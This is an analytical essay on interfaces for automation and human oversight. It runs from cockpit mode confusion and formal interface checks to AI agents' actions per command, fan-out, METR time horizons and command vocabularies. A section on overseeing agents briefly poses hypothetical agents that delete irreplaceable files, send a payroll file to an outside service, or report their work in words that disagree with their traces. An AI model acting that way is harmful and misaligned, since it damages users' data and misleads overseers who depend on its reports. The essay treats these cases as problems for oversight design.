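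Surveys suggest that pilots find VNAV hard to use in descent. Of 203 pilots at a major US airline, 73 percent used it in climb, 20 percent in descent and 5 percent on approach. The pilots were also asked about seven kinds of surprise, such as unpredictable speed targets and missed altitude restrictions. Depending on the kind, 14 to 78 percent said it happened at least occasionally. In a separate review of anonymous incident reports, 63 percent of the problems between pilots and cockpit systems involved the altitude and speed control that VNAV performs.

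The interface does not cause all of these problems. Sherry and colleagues attribute the low use in descent mainly to air traffic control, which gives short-term instructions that don't fit a flight plan entered in advance. Incident reports come only from pilots who choose to file them, so they show what pilots complain about but not how often things go wrong. *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Feary, McCrobie and colleagues, 1998) provides better evidence about the display itself. In that study, experienced pilots had gaps in their knowledge where similar labels stood for different behaviours, and pilots predicted the automation's behaviour significantly better when the feedback matched what the automation was doing.

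Sherry and colleagues judged the VNAV function against two existing principles for designing interfaces to complex automation: each control should invoke one behaviour, and each behaviour should have its own display. VNAV violates both. Their proposed changes include a separate button for capturing the path, or a small screen on the VNAV button that shows which behaviour a press would start.

These principles are stricter than Heymann and Degani's test. If each torque mode counts as a behaviour, the second principle would require eight displays for the transmission, although five are enough for the driver. Their advantage is that a designer can apply them without deciding what the user needs to know. But on a machine with thousands of states, a separate display for each would be as unusable as the spacecraft panel with a switch and lamp for every unit.

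### Mode confusion

VNAV can also leave pilots mistaken about which mode the aircraft is in. Rushby defines *mode confusion* as the system being in a different mode from the one its operator assumes. It is a mistaken belief, whereas a mode error is a wrong command. The belief may last a long time without consequence, until the operator acts or fails to act because of it.

The vertical speed wheel on an autopilot panel can have two different effects, but nothing on the panel marks the difference, and the display shows the same label for both. Sherry, Feary and colleagues explain in *Autopilot Tutor* that turning the wheel normally makes the aircraft climb or descend to the assigned altitude at the rate the pilot selects. But once the autopilot has begun to level off at that altitude, turning the wheel cancels the levelling-off, and the aircraft flies past it.

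In a NASA simulator study with twenty-two airline crews, one captain accidentally cancelled the autopilot's capture of the assigned altitude, 5,000 feet. A tenth of a second after the capture began, he turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute, and the aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet. "Oops, it didn't arm," he said, although it had. The aircraft finally levelled off at about 5,500 feet with an altitude warning sounding.

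The captain had, in effect, merged "climbing" with "beginning to level off", two states that are as incompatible as L2 and L3 in the transmission. The aircraft would stop at 5,000 feet if the captain turned the wheel during the climb, but not if the captain turned it after the aircraft had begun to level off.

In that case, the mode changed just before the captain acted. Modes are harder to track when the automation changes them without any action by the pilot. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied how pilots work with cockpit automation, called such systems "strong and silent". Sherry and colleagues explain that the automation is strong because it has a lot of authority over where the aircraft goes, and silent because the interface does not always show when its behavior changes. Airbus added a triple click for certain rare mode changes, similar to the alerts Tyapchenko recommended for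 the Soyuz panels, but the pilot still has to find out what has changed.

Since mode confusion is a mismatch between a system and someone's model of it, engineers can search for it before anyone flies. Rushby proposes writing down the system's actual behaviour and a plausible mental model as state machines and comparing them. Combéfis, Giannakopoulou and Pecheur (2016), in *Automatic Detection of Potential Automation Surprises for ADEPT Models*, built this kind of comparison into a tool for designing interfaces quickly, so designers can look for likely surprises while the design is still easy to change. Such a search finds only the surprises that follow from the mental model someone wrote down, so it can miss those of a pilot who misunderstands the system differently.

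### Accurate for what?

Heymann and Degani treat the machine and the task specification as "given and beyond dispute". Their method checks the interface against a list of distinctions that somebody has to write first. If that list contains a mistake, an interface can pass every check and still lack something the user needs.

The transmission's five-state display is accurate for the driver, but a mechanic checking whether the transmission shifts properly within Medium needs more detail. The display shows "Medium" whether the transmission is working or stuck in M1.

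The mechanic's list divides the driver's classes more finely. Any interface that is accurate for the finer list is also accurate for the coarser one, because someone who can always tell M1 from M2 can always tell that both are Medium. An interface that is accurate for the coarser list may not be accurate for the finer one. Adding distinctions can therefore make the smallest accurate interface larger, but never smaller. If the mechanic wants to tell all eight torque modes apart, the display needs eight states because none can be merged.

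Overseers are often in the mechanic's position, because they need to know whether the system is doing something it shouldn't. A designer who lists only the distinctions an operator needs may produce an interface that is accurate for operating the system but inadequate for overseeing it. For example, when a user deletes a folder, its icon disappears. This is accurate for someone who wants the folder gone, but it doesn't show whether the folder contained contracts, which a records manager has to know.

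Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, offer a standard that fits the overseer better. They accept that a complex system can behave in too many ways for an operator to know them all. But they require the operator's knowledge to be *sound*, so that everything the operator is said to know is true, and *adequate*, so that the operator can always recognise when the system is violating its specification.

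A person can tell two situations apart only if the information available to them differs between the two. A car's warning light for low brake fluid is an example. While the light is off, the driver cannot tell whether the fluid is leaking, only that it has not yet fallen below the critical level. If the light is unreliable, the driver cannot even tell a car with enough fluid from one with too little fluid and a broken light.

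A check on the interface also depends on how accurately the engineer has described the machine, including the ways it can fail. In *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents*, Barshi, Degani and colleagues attribute two fatal accidents to crews' inability to overcome the effects of a flight control program called MCAS. MCAS was meant to reproduce the control feel and pitching behaviour of an earlier 737, on which the new aircraft's certification was based, so it could be described as a program for keeping the pilots' existing model of the aircraft accurate. It could do so only while it worked as intended, and a description of the machine that left out its failures would not have revealed the danger.

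Unlike Heymann and Degani's method, Moses and Shamo's limits how many inferences the operator may have to make at any one moment, because people under time pressure can draw only a few conclusions in a row. A display can therefore fail even if it contains all the necessary information. This may be true of the displays used by VNAV pilots who have to combine several instruments and a set of memorised rules to identify a descent.

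### Systems that nobody can fully describe

All these methods start from a description of the machine. Engineers can derive one for an autopilot from its software, though the work is laborious. A learned system such as a neural network has no comparable list of states and rules. *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* suggests that matching a neural network's internal structure to what people want could be a billion times harder than it was for Norman's refrigerator. The figure is rhetorical, but the formal method fails on learned systems for specific reasons.

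One reason is the number of states. An AI agent's next action can depend on everything it has read and done so far, so almost every moment of its work is a new state. The number of pairs to compare grows roughly with the square of the number of states, and a million states give about 500 billion pairs. Another reason is that Heymann and Degani assume a deterministic machine, in which the same event in the same state always has the same result, and AI agents are usually not deterministic.

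Engineers can still describe the ordinary software around the agent. The program that gives an agent its tools might have four states: the agent may only read files, may delete them, is waiting for approval, or has stopped. An interface to that program can pass Heymann and Degani's test in full. The user of the crowded disk will then always know whether the agent can delete anything, but not which folders it will delete.

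An interface can also classify the agent's effects instead of its internal states. The file system can report every deletion, whatever the agent's reasons, and a display can sort these reports into "deleted from Downloads" and "deleted from anywhere else". This display accurately shows what has happened. But Heymann and Degani also require that the user can tell which class the system is about to enter, and nobody can predict that from a list of past deletions. Moses and Shamo's requirement is easier to meet because the overseer only has to recognise bad behaviour when it occurs. Recognising a deletion afterwards is of little use, though, if nobody can restore the file.

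Many agents also report on their own work in ordinary language. An autopilot's designers decide once which behaviours a label covers, and pilots can look this up even if the grouping is bad. When an agent reports that it has "removed temporary files", it has chosen those words for that report, and no manual defines which files they cover. A tester can compare a sample of such reports with traces of what the agent did and count how often they disagree. This gives an error rate for the sampled tasks, which is a weaker result than the one for the transmission, where the check covers every possible sequence of events.

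The user may also lack the expertise to judge whether a report matches the trace. *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource* points out that people use experts such as lawyers, accountants and programmers as interfaces to systems they don't understand, and that a non-expert often cannot tell good work from sloppy work. A user who turns to an agent because they don't understand a system has the same difficulty.

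The list of distinctions is also harder to write for an agent. The transmission's designers knew that it had three speeds and could not gain a fourth, but an agent that writes its own code can do things that nobody thought to put on the list. If the list separates temporary files from documents but does not mention shared folders, the display will show the deletion of a shared folder of temporary files as routine cleaning.

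## How many actions each command sets off, and how the number grows

Actions per command is the number of low-level actions a system carries out over some period, divided by the number of commands the person gives in that time. If a user gives an agent five commands in an afternoon and the agent makes 40 tool calls, the ratio is eight tool calls per command. A *tool call* is one use of a software tool by the agent, such as reading a file, editing it or running a typed command.

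As with the deleted folder, the number of actions depends on the level at which they are counted. Suppose the user with the full disk types "free up some space". The agent makes six tool calls to inspect folders and three to delete folders. The three deleted folders held 1,200 files, 50 of which existed nowhere else.

| Level counted | Actions for this one command |
|---|---|
| Processor instructions | Many millions |
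| System calls (a program's requests to the operating system) | More than 1,200, at least one per file |
| Tool calls | 9 |
| Files removed | 1,200 |
| Files lost for good | 50 |

An overseer should count *consequential changes*, meaning changes that the overseer would want to prevent, undo or at least know about. Here, those are probably the 50 lost files. The processor instructions and system calls follow from each deletion in a fixed way, so an overseer who accepts the deletion has no reason to check them. The number of tool calls depends too much on how the agent works. If the agent had put all three deletions into one script and run it with a single call, the count would have dropped from nine to seven, but the same files would be gone.

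Consequential changes are harder to count because someone must first decide which changes matter, as with Heymann and Degani's task specification. A records manager may care only about the contracts among the 50 files. Some consequential actions don't change any files, as when an agent opens a payroll file and sends its contents to an outside service.

### What the logs record

Researchers mostly count tool calls, because agent software already logs them. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected logs of programming sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share them. By April 2026, the collection contained about 63,000 *prompts* (the messages users send to an agent) and 355,000 tool calls, or about 5.6 tool calls per prompt.

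The September 2026 version sorts almost two million tool calls by type. About 16 percent edited or created a file, and about 23 percent only read or searched. If the shares were similar in April, each prompt led to about one direct file change. But another 46 percent were shell commands, which may or may not change something. One category includes both the command that lists files and the one that deletes them, so nobody can tell from these categories how many calls had consequences.

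In the April version, only 44 percent of the code that agents produced ended up in a *commit*, a set of changes that a developer saves to the project's history. The September figure was 59 percent. The agent may rewrite the rest, or the developer may throw it away.

The number of commands is uncertain too. *RealSWE* (2026) examined first requests from sessions in the same collection and found that more than half were text from agents and tools rather than users. If the same were true of all 63,000 prompts, each prompt written by a person would have set off an average of more than 11 tool calls instead of 5.6. First requests may be unusual, but dividing by the number of recorded "user" messages risks counting a machine's messages as a person's commands. The result also depends on whether a click on "allow" counts as a command.

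### Four causes of growth

As software gains layers, a command sets off more steps even though its meaning stays the same. Saving a document once meant writing it to a disk, but it may now also upload the document, keep the previous version and update a search index. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, interviewed 53 of its engineers and researchers about their use of AI. Some compared using AI to the earlier move to higher-level programming languages. One pointed out that this move had caused most engineers to lose their deep understanding of how programs handle memory.

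An overseer can usually ignore such extra steps if they are reliable and don't affect anything that matters. But some do have consequences, such as when deleting a photo on a phone that synchronises with other devices also deletes it from those devices.

In robotics, the number of actions per command usually grows because each command controls *more machines*. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes a field experiment in which one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The user issued commands called tactics, which work much like Miller's plays. For example, the "overhead scan" tactic divides an area into regions and can send several aircraft to them with separate "move-to" orders.

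*Longer unattended runs* let a single machine take more steps between commands from a person. A mistake early in a run can spoil every step that builds on it. This differs from the risk with a swarm, where one mistaken order can go wrong in many places at once.

Agents that start other agents multiply the number of actions. Suppose an agent takes ten actions, five of which each start another agent. Those five agents do the same, and the 25 agents they start take ten actions each without starting any more. The total is 10 + 50 + 250 = 310 actions, but someone who reads only the first agent's trace will see just ten of them.

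*Codified Context* (2026) reports a count that includes this kind of chaining. Over 70 days of work on one software project, 2,801 human prompts led to 16,522 autonomous agent turns, or about six per prompt. These turns included exploring files, calling tools, reviewing plans and consulting specialist agents. The figure is close to the 5.6 tool calls in *SWE-chat* only by coincidence, because agent turns and tool calls are different units.

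### Command complexity

Robotics researchers have long studied how an operator's work grows as robots are added. Lewis, Wang and Scerri borrowed an idea from computer science, where a program's complexity is how its running time grows with the size of its input. As Taranta and colleagues summarize it, *command complexity* is how the number of decisions and actions an operator needs for a task grows with the number of robots, *n*.

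With constant complexity, O(1), the operator's effort stays the same however many robots there are. For example, one order can send the whole group to a building. With linear complexity, O(*n*), each robot works independently and needs its own instructions, so 20 robots take twice as much effort as 10.

The operator's effort can also grow faster than the number of robots if the robots have to coordinate closely. Lewis and his co-authors give the example of two vehicles pushing the corners of a box. The operator has to switch back and forth between them to keep the box straight. If every pair in a larger group needed this attention, the operator would have to manage six pairs with four robots and 28 pairs with eight.

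The ratio of actions to commands rises as the effort per robot falls, and vice versa. Suppose each robot carries out 50 actions. If every robot needs its own command, the ratio is 50 regardless of the number of robots. If one command is enough for all of them, the ratio is 500 for ten robots and 5,000 for 100. If the robots need close coordination, the number of commands grows faster than the number of actions, so the ratio falls. A rising ratio therefore makes a large group manageable for its operator.

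An operator who steers a whole group of robots with one command gives up control over individual robots. *Steering a Particle Swarm Using Global Inputs and Swarm Statistics* (Shahrokhi, Lin and colleagues, 2017) describes a series of online games in which thousands of people steered simulated particles. All the particles obeyed the same command, so when a player steered left, every particle went left. In one game, players used between one and 500 particles to push a hexagon through an S-shaped maze. The particles' total area, total force and maximum speed were the same for every group size. Players were fastest with about 130 particles, and times rose only gradually between 50 and 500.

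The researchers also proved that, however many particles there are, a shared command can set their average position and average velocity but cannot steer the particles independently.

In another game with 100 particles, players who saw only the average position finished faster than those who saw every particle. The average position is enough to operate the swarm, but someone responsible for each particle would need to know if six were stuck behind a wall.

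The experiment with 174 vehicles also separated operating from overseeing. One person gave the commands, but Taranta and colleagues describe four other human roles. A commander planned the mission and kept track of the situation, an engineer monitored the network and the condition of individual vehicles, a field officer handled logistics and safety, and support staff recovered and redeployed vehicles. The team divided the work this way partly because one person could carry only so much responsibility. The experiment did have one operator for 174 vehicles, but that does not mean one person could look after them all.

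### Fan-out

An operator who has to instruct each robot separately can run only a limited number of them. In 2003, Olsen and Goodrich proposed *fan-out* as an estimate of that number for robots of the same kind. It is roughly the time a robot can work alone divided by the time the operator spends instructing it.

Suppose an AI agent works for 60 minutes after five minutes of instruction. In that time, the person can instruct 60 / 5 = 12 other agents, so the fan-out is 12. Taranta and colleagues' formula also includes the first agent, which gives (60 + 5) / 5 = 13.

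If the person also spends ten minutes reviewing what each agent did, each agent takes up 15 minutes of the person's time. The fan-out is then 60 / 15 = 4, two thirds lower than it appeared without the review. The other version gives 5.

Longer runs raise the fan-out, but by how much depends on whether reviews also get longer. The table uses the simpler formula and assumes five minutes of instruction throughout.

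| Length of run | No review | Ten minutes of review | Review takes a sixth of the run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 hours | 24 | 8 | 4.8 |
| 4 hours | 48 | 16 | 5.3 |
| 8 hours | 96 | 32 | 5.6 |

The last column can never reach six. The person spends ten minutes on review for every hour an agent works, so six agents would fill the whole hour and leave no time for instructions. More generally, if review takes a fraction *r* of the run time, the fan-out stays below 1/*r*, however long the agents can work. The person can exceed that limit only by reviewing a smaller share of the work or reviewing it faster.

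Even these numbers are optimistic, because they count the whole run as time when the agent needs no attention. Fan-out should be calculated from *neglect time*, which is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. If the agent tends to go wrong after ten minutes, its neglect time is ten minutes, even if it runs for another 50. With five minutes of instruction and no review, the fan-out is only two. The formula also assumes that agents need attention one at a time, but if three finish together, two have to wait.

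Shahrokhi and colleagues describe a later study in which Olsen and Wood tested the idea by having people assign goals to simulated robots searching an area. Performance levelled off at about eight robots, with diminishing returns beyond that. Olsen and Wood suspected that this number depended heavily on the task. Other researchers later found that an operator could command eight to twelve robots at once, depending on various factors.

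Shahrokhi and colleagues conclude from their own games that some tasks have no plateau. This is consistent with the earlier results, because their players gave a single command to all the particles, so an extra particle took no extra time to instruct. The plateau at eight comes from dealing with robots separately and isn't a general limit on how many machines a person can command.

### Counts from AI agents in use

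Anthropic analysed 200,000 transcripts from February and August 2025 in which its staff used Claude Code, its programming agent. For each transcript, it measured the longest series of tool calls that Claude made without human input. The average length of that series rose from 9.8 calls in February to 21.2 in August, while the average number of human turns per transcript fell from 6.2 to 4.1.

In its summary, Anthropic writes that Claude Code now "generally handles around 20" actions before it needs human input. This overstates the result, which measures the longest series of actions in a transcript, not a typical one. For example, if a session's three turns have 2, 3 and 10 tool calls, and the longest grows to 20, the maximum doubles but the average rises only from 5 to 8.3.

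The work also changed, with the share of transcripts in which staff built new features rising from 14 to 37 percent and the share involving design or planning rising from 1 to 10 percent. Some of the growth in actions per command may therefore come from people giving Claude larger jobs, rather than using fewer commands for the same job. Both changes matter to an overseer, but only the second means that people direct the same work less closely than they used to. Anthropic's staff also have early access to new tools, and the company warns that the findings probably don't generalise to other organisations.

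Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers outside users as well, analysing about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt set off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. This is an average over prompts, so its difference from the earlier 21.2 does not show that the ratio has halved. Anthropic gives one figure for the whole period, so we cannot tell from it whether the ratio grew during those seven months.

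Claude took about eight actions per turn when users made more than 80 percent of the decisions about how to carry out the work, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80 percent of the decisions about what to do.

The number of actions per prompt also rose with the user's expertise. A typical prompt set off about five actions in sessions where Claude rated the user a novice and about 12 where it rated the user an expert. The ratings concern expertise in the task at hand, so an accountant who has never programmed can count as an expert at specifying an accounting script. Much of the gap reflects other differences between the sessions. After controlling for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation, the model and the month, each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9 percent to the number of actions. That compounds to an increase of about 41 percent, while the uncontrolled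 number more than doubled.

So the ratio can grow without any change in the software, as users learn to give instructions that keep an agent working for longer. Growth of this kind may be harmless or even welcome, since the people who set off the most actions are also best able to judge the result. But the study excludes sessions that run without a person taking part, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, and the ratio may well be highest in those sessions.

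### What METR's time horizons measure

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents comes from METR, a research nonprofit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's *50 percent time horizon* as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR estimates how long an expert needs for each task, fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time, and finds the time at which the chance is 50 percent.

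In the 2025 paper, leading models such as OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In 2026, Baumann and colleagues cited a METR estimate of 12 hours.

The enlarged test that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or longer. METR's page of current results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

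The human times are also uncertain. In March 2026, METR estimated that correcting for errors in them could lower the horizons of leading models by about 30 percent, though it could not rule out no reduction or one as large as 60 percent. A 30 percent reduction would lower a 12-hour horizon to about eight and a half hours, and a 60 percent reduction would lower it to just under five.

Horizons also apply only to the kind of task tested. The original tasks mostly involved software and research. In January 2026, METR noted that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. It put one Claude model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

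Even a perfectly measured time horizon would not give the number of actions per command, because it is expressed in the hours a person would need for the task. The newsletter Latent Space quotes Anthropic's explanation that METR's figure measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model runs. An agent might do twelve hours' worth of tedious renaming with one short script, in a single tool call, but need 500 calls for another task that would take a person just as long.

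METR's tests also don't measure how many commands people give, because no one steps in while the agent works. A developer might give an agent the same twelve-hour job in thirty pieces and correct it after each one. Many people would split up a job this way if the agent failed at it half the time. With longer horizons, one command can set off much more work, but only records of actual use can show whether people give such commands.

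### Where the ratio has stayed flat

Most turns are still short. In its 2026 study of agent autonomy, Anthropic found that the median Claude Code turn lasted around 45 seconds and changed little between October 2025 and January 2026. Over the same period, the longest turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Baumann and colleagues also found a fairly stable median for Claude Code, about 20 seconds from January to September 2026, but the longest turns in their data fluctuated.

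These studies measured time, and a faster model can make more tool calls in the same 45 seconds. A stable median can also hide growth among individual users. Anthropic suggests that the median stayed flat because inexperienced users, who give Claude less freedom, kept joining. For example, if ten experienced users go from 10 to 12 actions per prompt while ten newcomers start at 5, the average falls from 10 to 8.5 even though no user's ratio has fallen.

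An overseer should also pay attention to the rare long turns. If 100 developers at a company each send 50 prompts a day, and one turn in a thousand is very long, the company will have about five very long turns every day.

The trend also depends on what one counts. In the *SWE-chat* data, the median turn stayed short, but the share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the committed code rose from under 20 percent in February 2026 to over 50 percent in recent months. This figure is based on the agent's share of the code, so it doesn't measure how much code each prompt produced. But it shows that people can hand over much more of a job without the typical turn getting longer.

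In other systems, designers deliberately keep the number of actions per command constant. Each command on the Soyuz-7K panels switched a single unit on or off, however many units the spacecraft had. Every additional unit therefore needed two more commands, and the cosmonaut had one more name to learn.

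## How many concepts an operator can handle

A Soyuz-7K panel could issue 384 commands, but it named the units of only one system at a time. The size of an interface's vocabulary therefore depends on which concepts one counts:

- Concepts *offered* are all those in the interface, including the ones behind menus and in dialog boxes.
- Concepts *visible* are those on display at a given moment.
- Concepts *used* are those a particular person uses over some period.
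- Concepts *needed together* are those a person has to keep in mind, or deal with, at the same moment.

These counts can differ widely. *Characterizing Large-Scale Use of a Direct Manipulation Application in the Wild* (Lafreniere, Bunt and colleagues, 2009) analysed two years of logs from 211 users of GIMP, an image editor with about 500 commands. The average user used 34 of them during the study and about nine in any one session. The number needed together must have been lower still, since people usually crop a picture first and sharpen it afterwards. The logs recorded only commands that changed the image, so the true number used was somewhat higher.

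Designers can reduce the number of commands a user sees without reducing the number the program offers. Office 2000 hid some items in its menus and toolbars, which Microsoft's *Combating the Perception of Bloat (Why the UI, Part 3)* compares to a child tidying a room by pushing everything under the bed. Office 2007 went further and showed the commands for tables only when the user had selected a table, so someone who wondered what Word could do with tables had to insert one to find out.

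### Why vocabularies grow

A program needs new concepts when it gains functions that its old concepts can't express. A word processor that can make tables needs commands for rows, columns and merged cells. New functions can also split an old concept. Once the program can track changes, "delete" may mean removing a sentence or marking it as removed, and users have to know which will happen.

The number of commands can grow faster than the number of concepts, because concepts combine. *Echoes from Space* describes a program for designing buildings that has 627 commands and 3,735 properties, grouped under 48 entities such as walls, beams and stairs. Someone who knows what "extend" does to a wall can guess what it does to a beam. The Xerox Star likewise had four function keys that worked on every type of data.

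Old commands rarely disappear. Microsoft's *Tipping the Scale (Why the UI, Part 5)* explains that when the company removes a feature that hardly anyone uses, the few who rely on it complain bitterly. It also rejects selling half of Word, because nobody has worked out which half most people would want. Splitting Word into eight smaller programs would have given each one a manageable menu, but customers kept asking for more integration.

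An old command can remain even after a new one replaces it. In *CommunityCommands*, Matejka, Li and colleagues (2009) describe a system that recommends commands to users of AutoCAD, a technical drawing program. To stop it from recommending commands that users didn't need, they spent about two hours with an expert and found 17 cases in which a user would want one of two commands but not both. For example, AutoCAD had both HATCH and BHATCH, which did the same thing, because one was left over from earlier versions.

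The best-known figures on the growth in commands come from Microsoft Word. According to Harris's internal draft *The Office 12 User Interface System* (2004), Word 2.0 had around 100 commands and two toolbars. Word 2003 had about 1,500 commands, or closer to 1,900 with ready-made shapes, cursor movements and a few debugging commands. It also had 30 top-level toolbars and 25 task panes (panels at the side of the window). Harris was arguing for a new interface, so he had a reason to stress the growth, and his figure for Word 2.0 is only a round number. He also dates Word 2.0 to 1988, but Microsoft's *Ye Olde Museum Of Office Past (Why the UI, Part 2)* says that version 1.0 for Windows shipped in 1989, so the fifteenfold increase took less time than he suggests.

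AutoCAD's vocabulary grew more steadily. *Deploying CommunityCommands* (Li, Matejka and colleagues, 2015) describes the growth as linear and consistent, and charts it from 1990 to 2010 on an axis that ends at 1,000 commands. That means AutoCAD gained at most about 50 commands a year, or one a week. A user who had been there from the start could have kept up, but a newcomer in 2010 faced two decades of additions at once.

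But the 2009 paper from the same research group gives AutoCAD about 2,000 commands, and the list in CAD Forum's *AutoCAD command history* has 1,571. As with low-level actions, anyone counting commands has to specify what the count includes. For Word 97, *Are We All In the Same “Bloat”?* (McGrenere and Moore, 2000) reports 265 functions in the menus, toolbars and other parts of the default window, and 709 options in the dialog boxes one step below. It also cites a magazine article that gave the same program 1,033 functions without explaining the count.

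### How much of a vocabulary people use

People use a small part of what large programs offer. The table adds two older studies that Lafreniere and colleagues summarise, one of the UNIX command line and one of Word 6.0.

| Software | Commands or functions | Used by one person | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoCAD | About 2,000 | 31–40 (most common range) | Logs |
| UNIX | 1,307 (all that anyone in the study used) | 50 (average) | Logs over four months |
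| Word 6.0 | 642 | 152 (average) | Logs over 3 to 11 months |
| GIMP | About 500 | 34 (average) | Logs of changes to images over two years |
| Word 97 | 265 | 72 (average) | Interviews |

These numbers are not fully comparable, because the Word 6.0 study had only 16 users and the researchers recorded more different commands for users they watched longer. Still, the number of commands used does not rise with the number offered. AutoCAD had about four times as many commands as GIMP, but the typical user of each program used about the same number.

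Use is also concentrated on a few commands. In AutoCAD, ten commands made up half of everything users did, and 100 made up 93 percent. In Word 2003, according to Microsoft's *No Distaste for Paste (Why the UI, Part 7)*, five commands accounted for about 32 percent of use, and Paste alone for more than 11 percent. After the first ten or so, use varied much less from one command to the next.

The other commands can still be useful, because different people use different ones. The vast majority of GIMP's commands were each used by at most a tenth of its users. Much of a large command set exists to serve different kinds of user, and no user has to learn all of it.

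Settings follow a similar pattern. In *Hey, You Have Given Me Too Many Knobs!*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2015) studied how thousands of customers had configured a commercial storage system and how hundreds of users had configured two open-source programs. They concluded that the makers of the storage system could remove 51.9 percent of its settings and simplify 19.7 percent of the rest with little effect on existing customers. Unused settings still matter for oversight because, unlike unused commands, they affect the system through their default values.

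Unlike an operator, an overseer can't always ignore the commands they haven't learned. Someone who edits photos with 34 commands decides which 34 to learn. If an AI agent edits the photos, it may use any of the 500, and the person checking its work has to understand the ones it used.

### Choosing among known options

The *Hick–Hyman law* describes how long people take to choose. The psychologists William Hick and Ray Hyman had people respond as quickly as possible to one of several signals, for example by pressing the key that belonged to a lamp. For *n* equally likely options, the time is roughly

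time = *a* + *b* · log₂(*n* + 1)

Here *a* is the time for everything except the choice, such as seeing the signal and moving a finger, and *b* is the time that each extra *bit* of choice adds. Each doubling of *n* + 1 adds one bit.

Suppose *a* is 0.2 seconds and *b* is 0.15 seconds. With seven options, the logarithm of 8 is 3, so the choice takes 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65 seconds. With 63 options, nine times as many, the logarithm of 64 is 6, so the choice takes 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1 seconds, less than half a second longer. If some options are chosen much more often than others, as Paste is in Word, the average time is even shorter.

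The formula estimates how long practised users take to choose when they already know every option and where it is. These times are short. For all 1,500 commands of Word 2003, the formula gives about 1.8 seconds, but nobody could choose that fast because nobody knows every command and where it is.

Learning the options takes much longer. At two minutes per command, a user would need 50 hours to learn every command in Word 2003. The options also become harder to tell apart as their number grows. Seven options form 21 pairs that a user could mix up, and 63 form 1,953. Most of these pairs look nothing alike, but a designer who adds a command has to keep it distinct from every existing one.

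Newcomers also have to search for the item they want. *A Predictive Model of Menu Performance* (Cockburn, Gutwin and Greenberg, 2007) models a newcomer's time as growing in proportion to the length of the menu, because newcomers read the items one after another. Experts remember where each item is, so their time follows the Hick–Hyman law. At a quarter of a second per item, a newcomer would take about eight seconds on average to find an item in an unordered menu of 64, while an expert would take 1.1 seconds by the earlier formula.

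### Broad menus and deep menus

A designer can put 64 items in a single *broad* menu or split them into a *deeper* structure of eight menus with eight items each. Experts should be slightly faster with the single menu, because each extra menu adds another *a*. With the numbers above, one choice among 64 items takes about 1.1 seconds, and two choices among eight take about 1.35. Newcomers should be faster with the split menus if they open the right one first, since they read about nine items on average instead of 32.

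Experiments roughly support this. *The Depth/Breadth Tradeoff in Hierarchical Computer Menus* (D. P. Miller, 1981) compared four arrangements of 64 words, from a single menu to six levels with two items each. People did best with two levels of eight. Larson and Czerwinski (1998) tested web pages that led to 512 items. People were slower with three levels of eight links than with two levels of 16 and 32 links, so eight isn't a general maximum for menu length.

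Deep menus fail when users can't guess which category a command is in. Someone who wants page numbers in a document may look under "Format" when the command is under "Insert", and each wrong guess means reading another menu. Microsoft's designers thought a single menu with eight well-organised commands works well, but a three-level menu with 35 loosely related ones can be a disaster. This was their opinion, not a test result, but it fits the experiments, since loosely related commands give users little to guess from.

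### Keeping several concepts in mind

*Working memory* holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) reported that people can repeat about seven items, such as digits or words, right after hearing them. Cowan's *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) argued that the capacity of working memory is closer to four items when people cannot rehearse or combine them.

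The limit of seven applies to concepts that a user needs together and that the display does not keep in view, such as the readings from several instruments that a pilot has to combine to work out which kind of descent VNAV is flying. Designers sometimes mistakenly treat seven as the maximum length for a menu, but menu items stay on the screen, so the user doesn't have to remember them.

Both Miller and Cowan counted *chunks*, groups of items that a person has learned to treat as one unit. The letters F, B and I are three chunks to a child but one to an adult who knows the agency. Good abstractions work the same way. "Watch a film" takes up one place in memory, while the steps for three devices would take several. So a higher-level vocabulary can let people think about more of a system at once, as long as they don't need the details inside each chunk.

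Chunking helps less when the details affect each other. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on the others. Participants became slower and less accurate when the number of interacting variables rose from three to four, and with five they did no better than chance. An operator has a similar problem if a valve's effect depends on the pressure, the temperature, the level in a tank and the mode of a controller. Even with all of these on the screen, the operator may not see what opening the valve will do.

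### Alarm floods

An alarm is a display item that stands for a concept, such as "pump fault". Refinery operators may know hundreds of alarms and normally deal with them one at a time. In an *alarm flood*, alarms come faster than the operators can respond. The machine determines both how fast alarms come and which concepts the operators need.

The process industries have adopted benchmarks for how many alarms an operator can handle. In the guide to alarm systems from EEMUA, a British association of companies that use industrial equipment, a long-run average of less than one alarm per operator every ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. Under the American standard ISA-18.2, more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator is a flood. These figures are rules of thumb. An operator can dismiss some alarms in seconds, while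 a single unfamiliar one may take the whole ten minutes.

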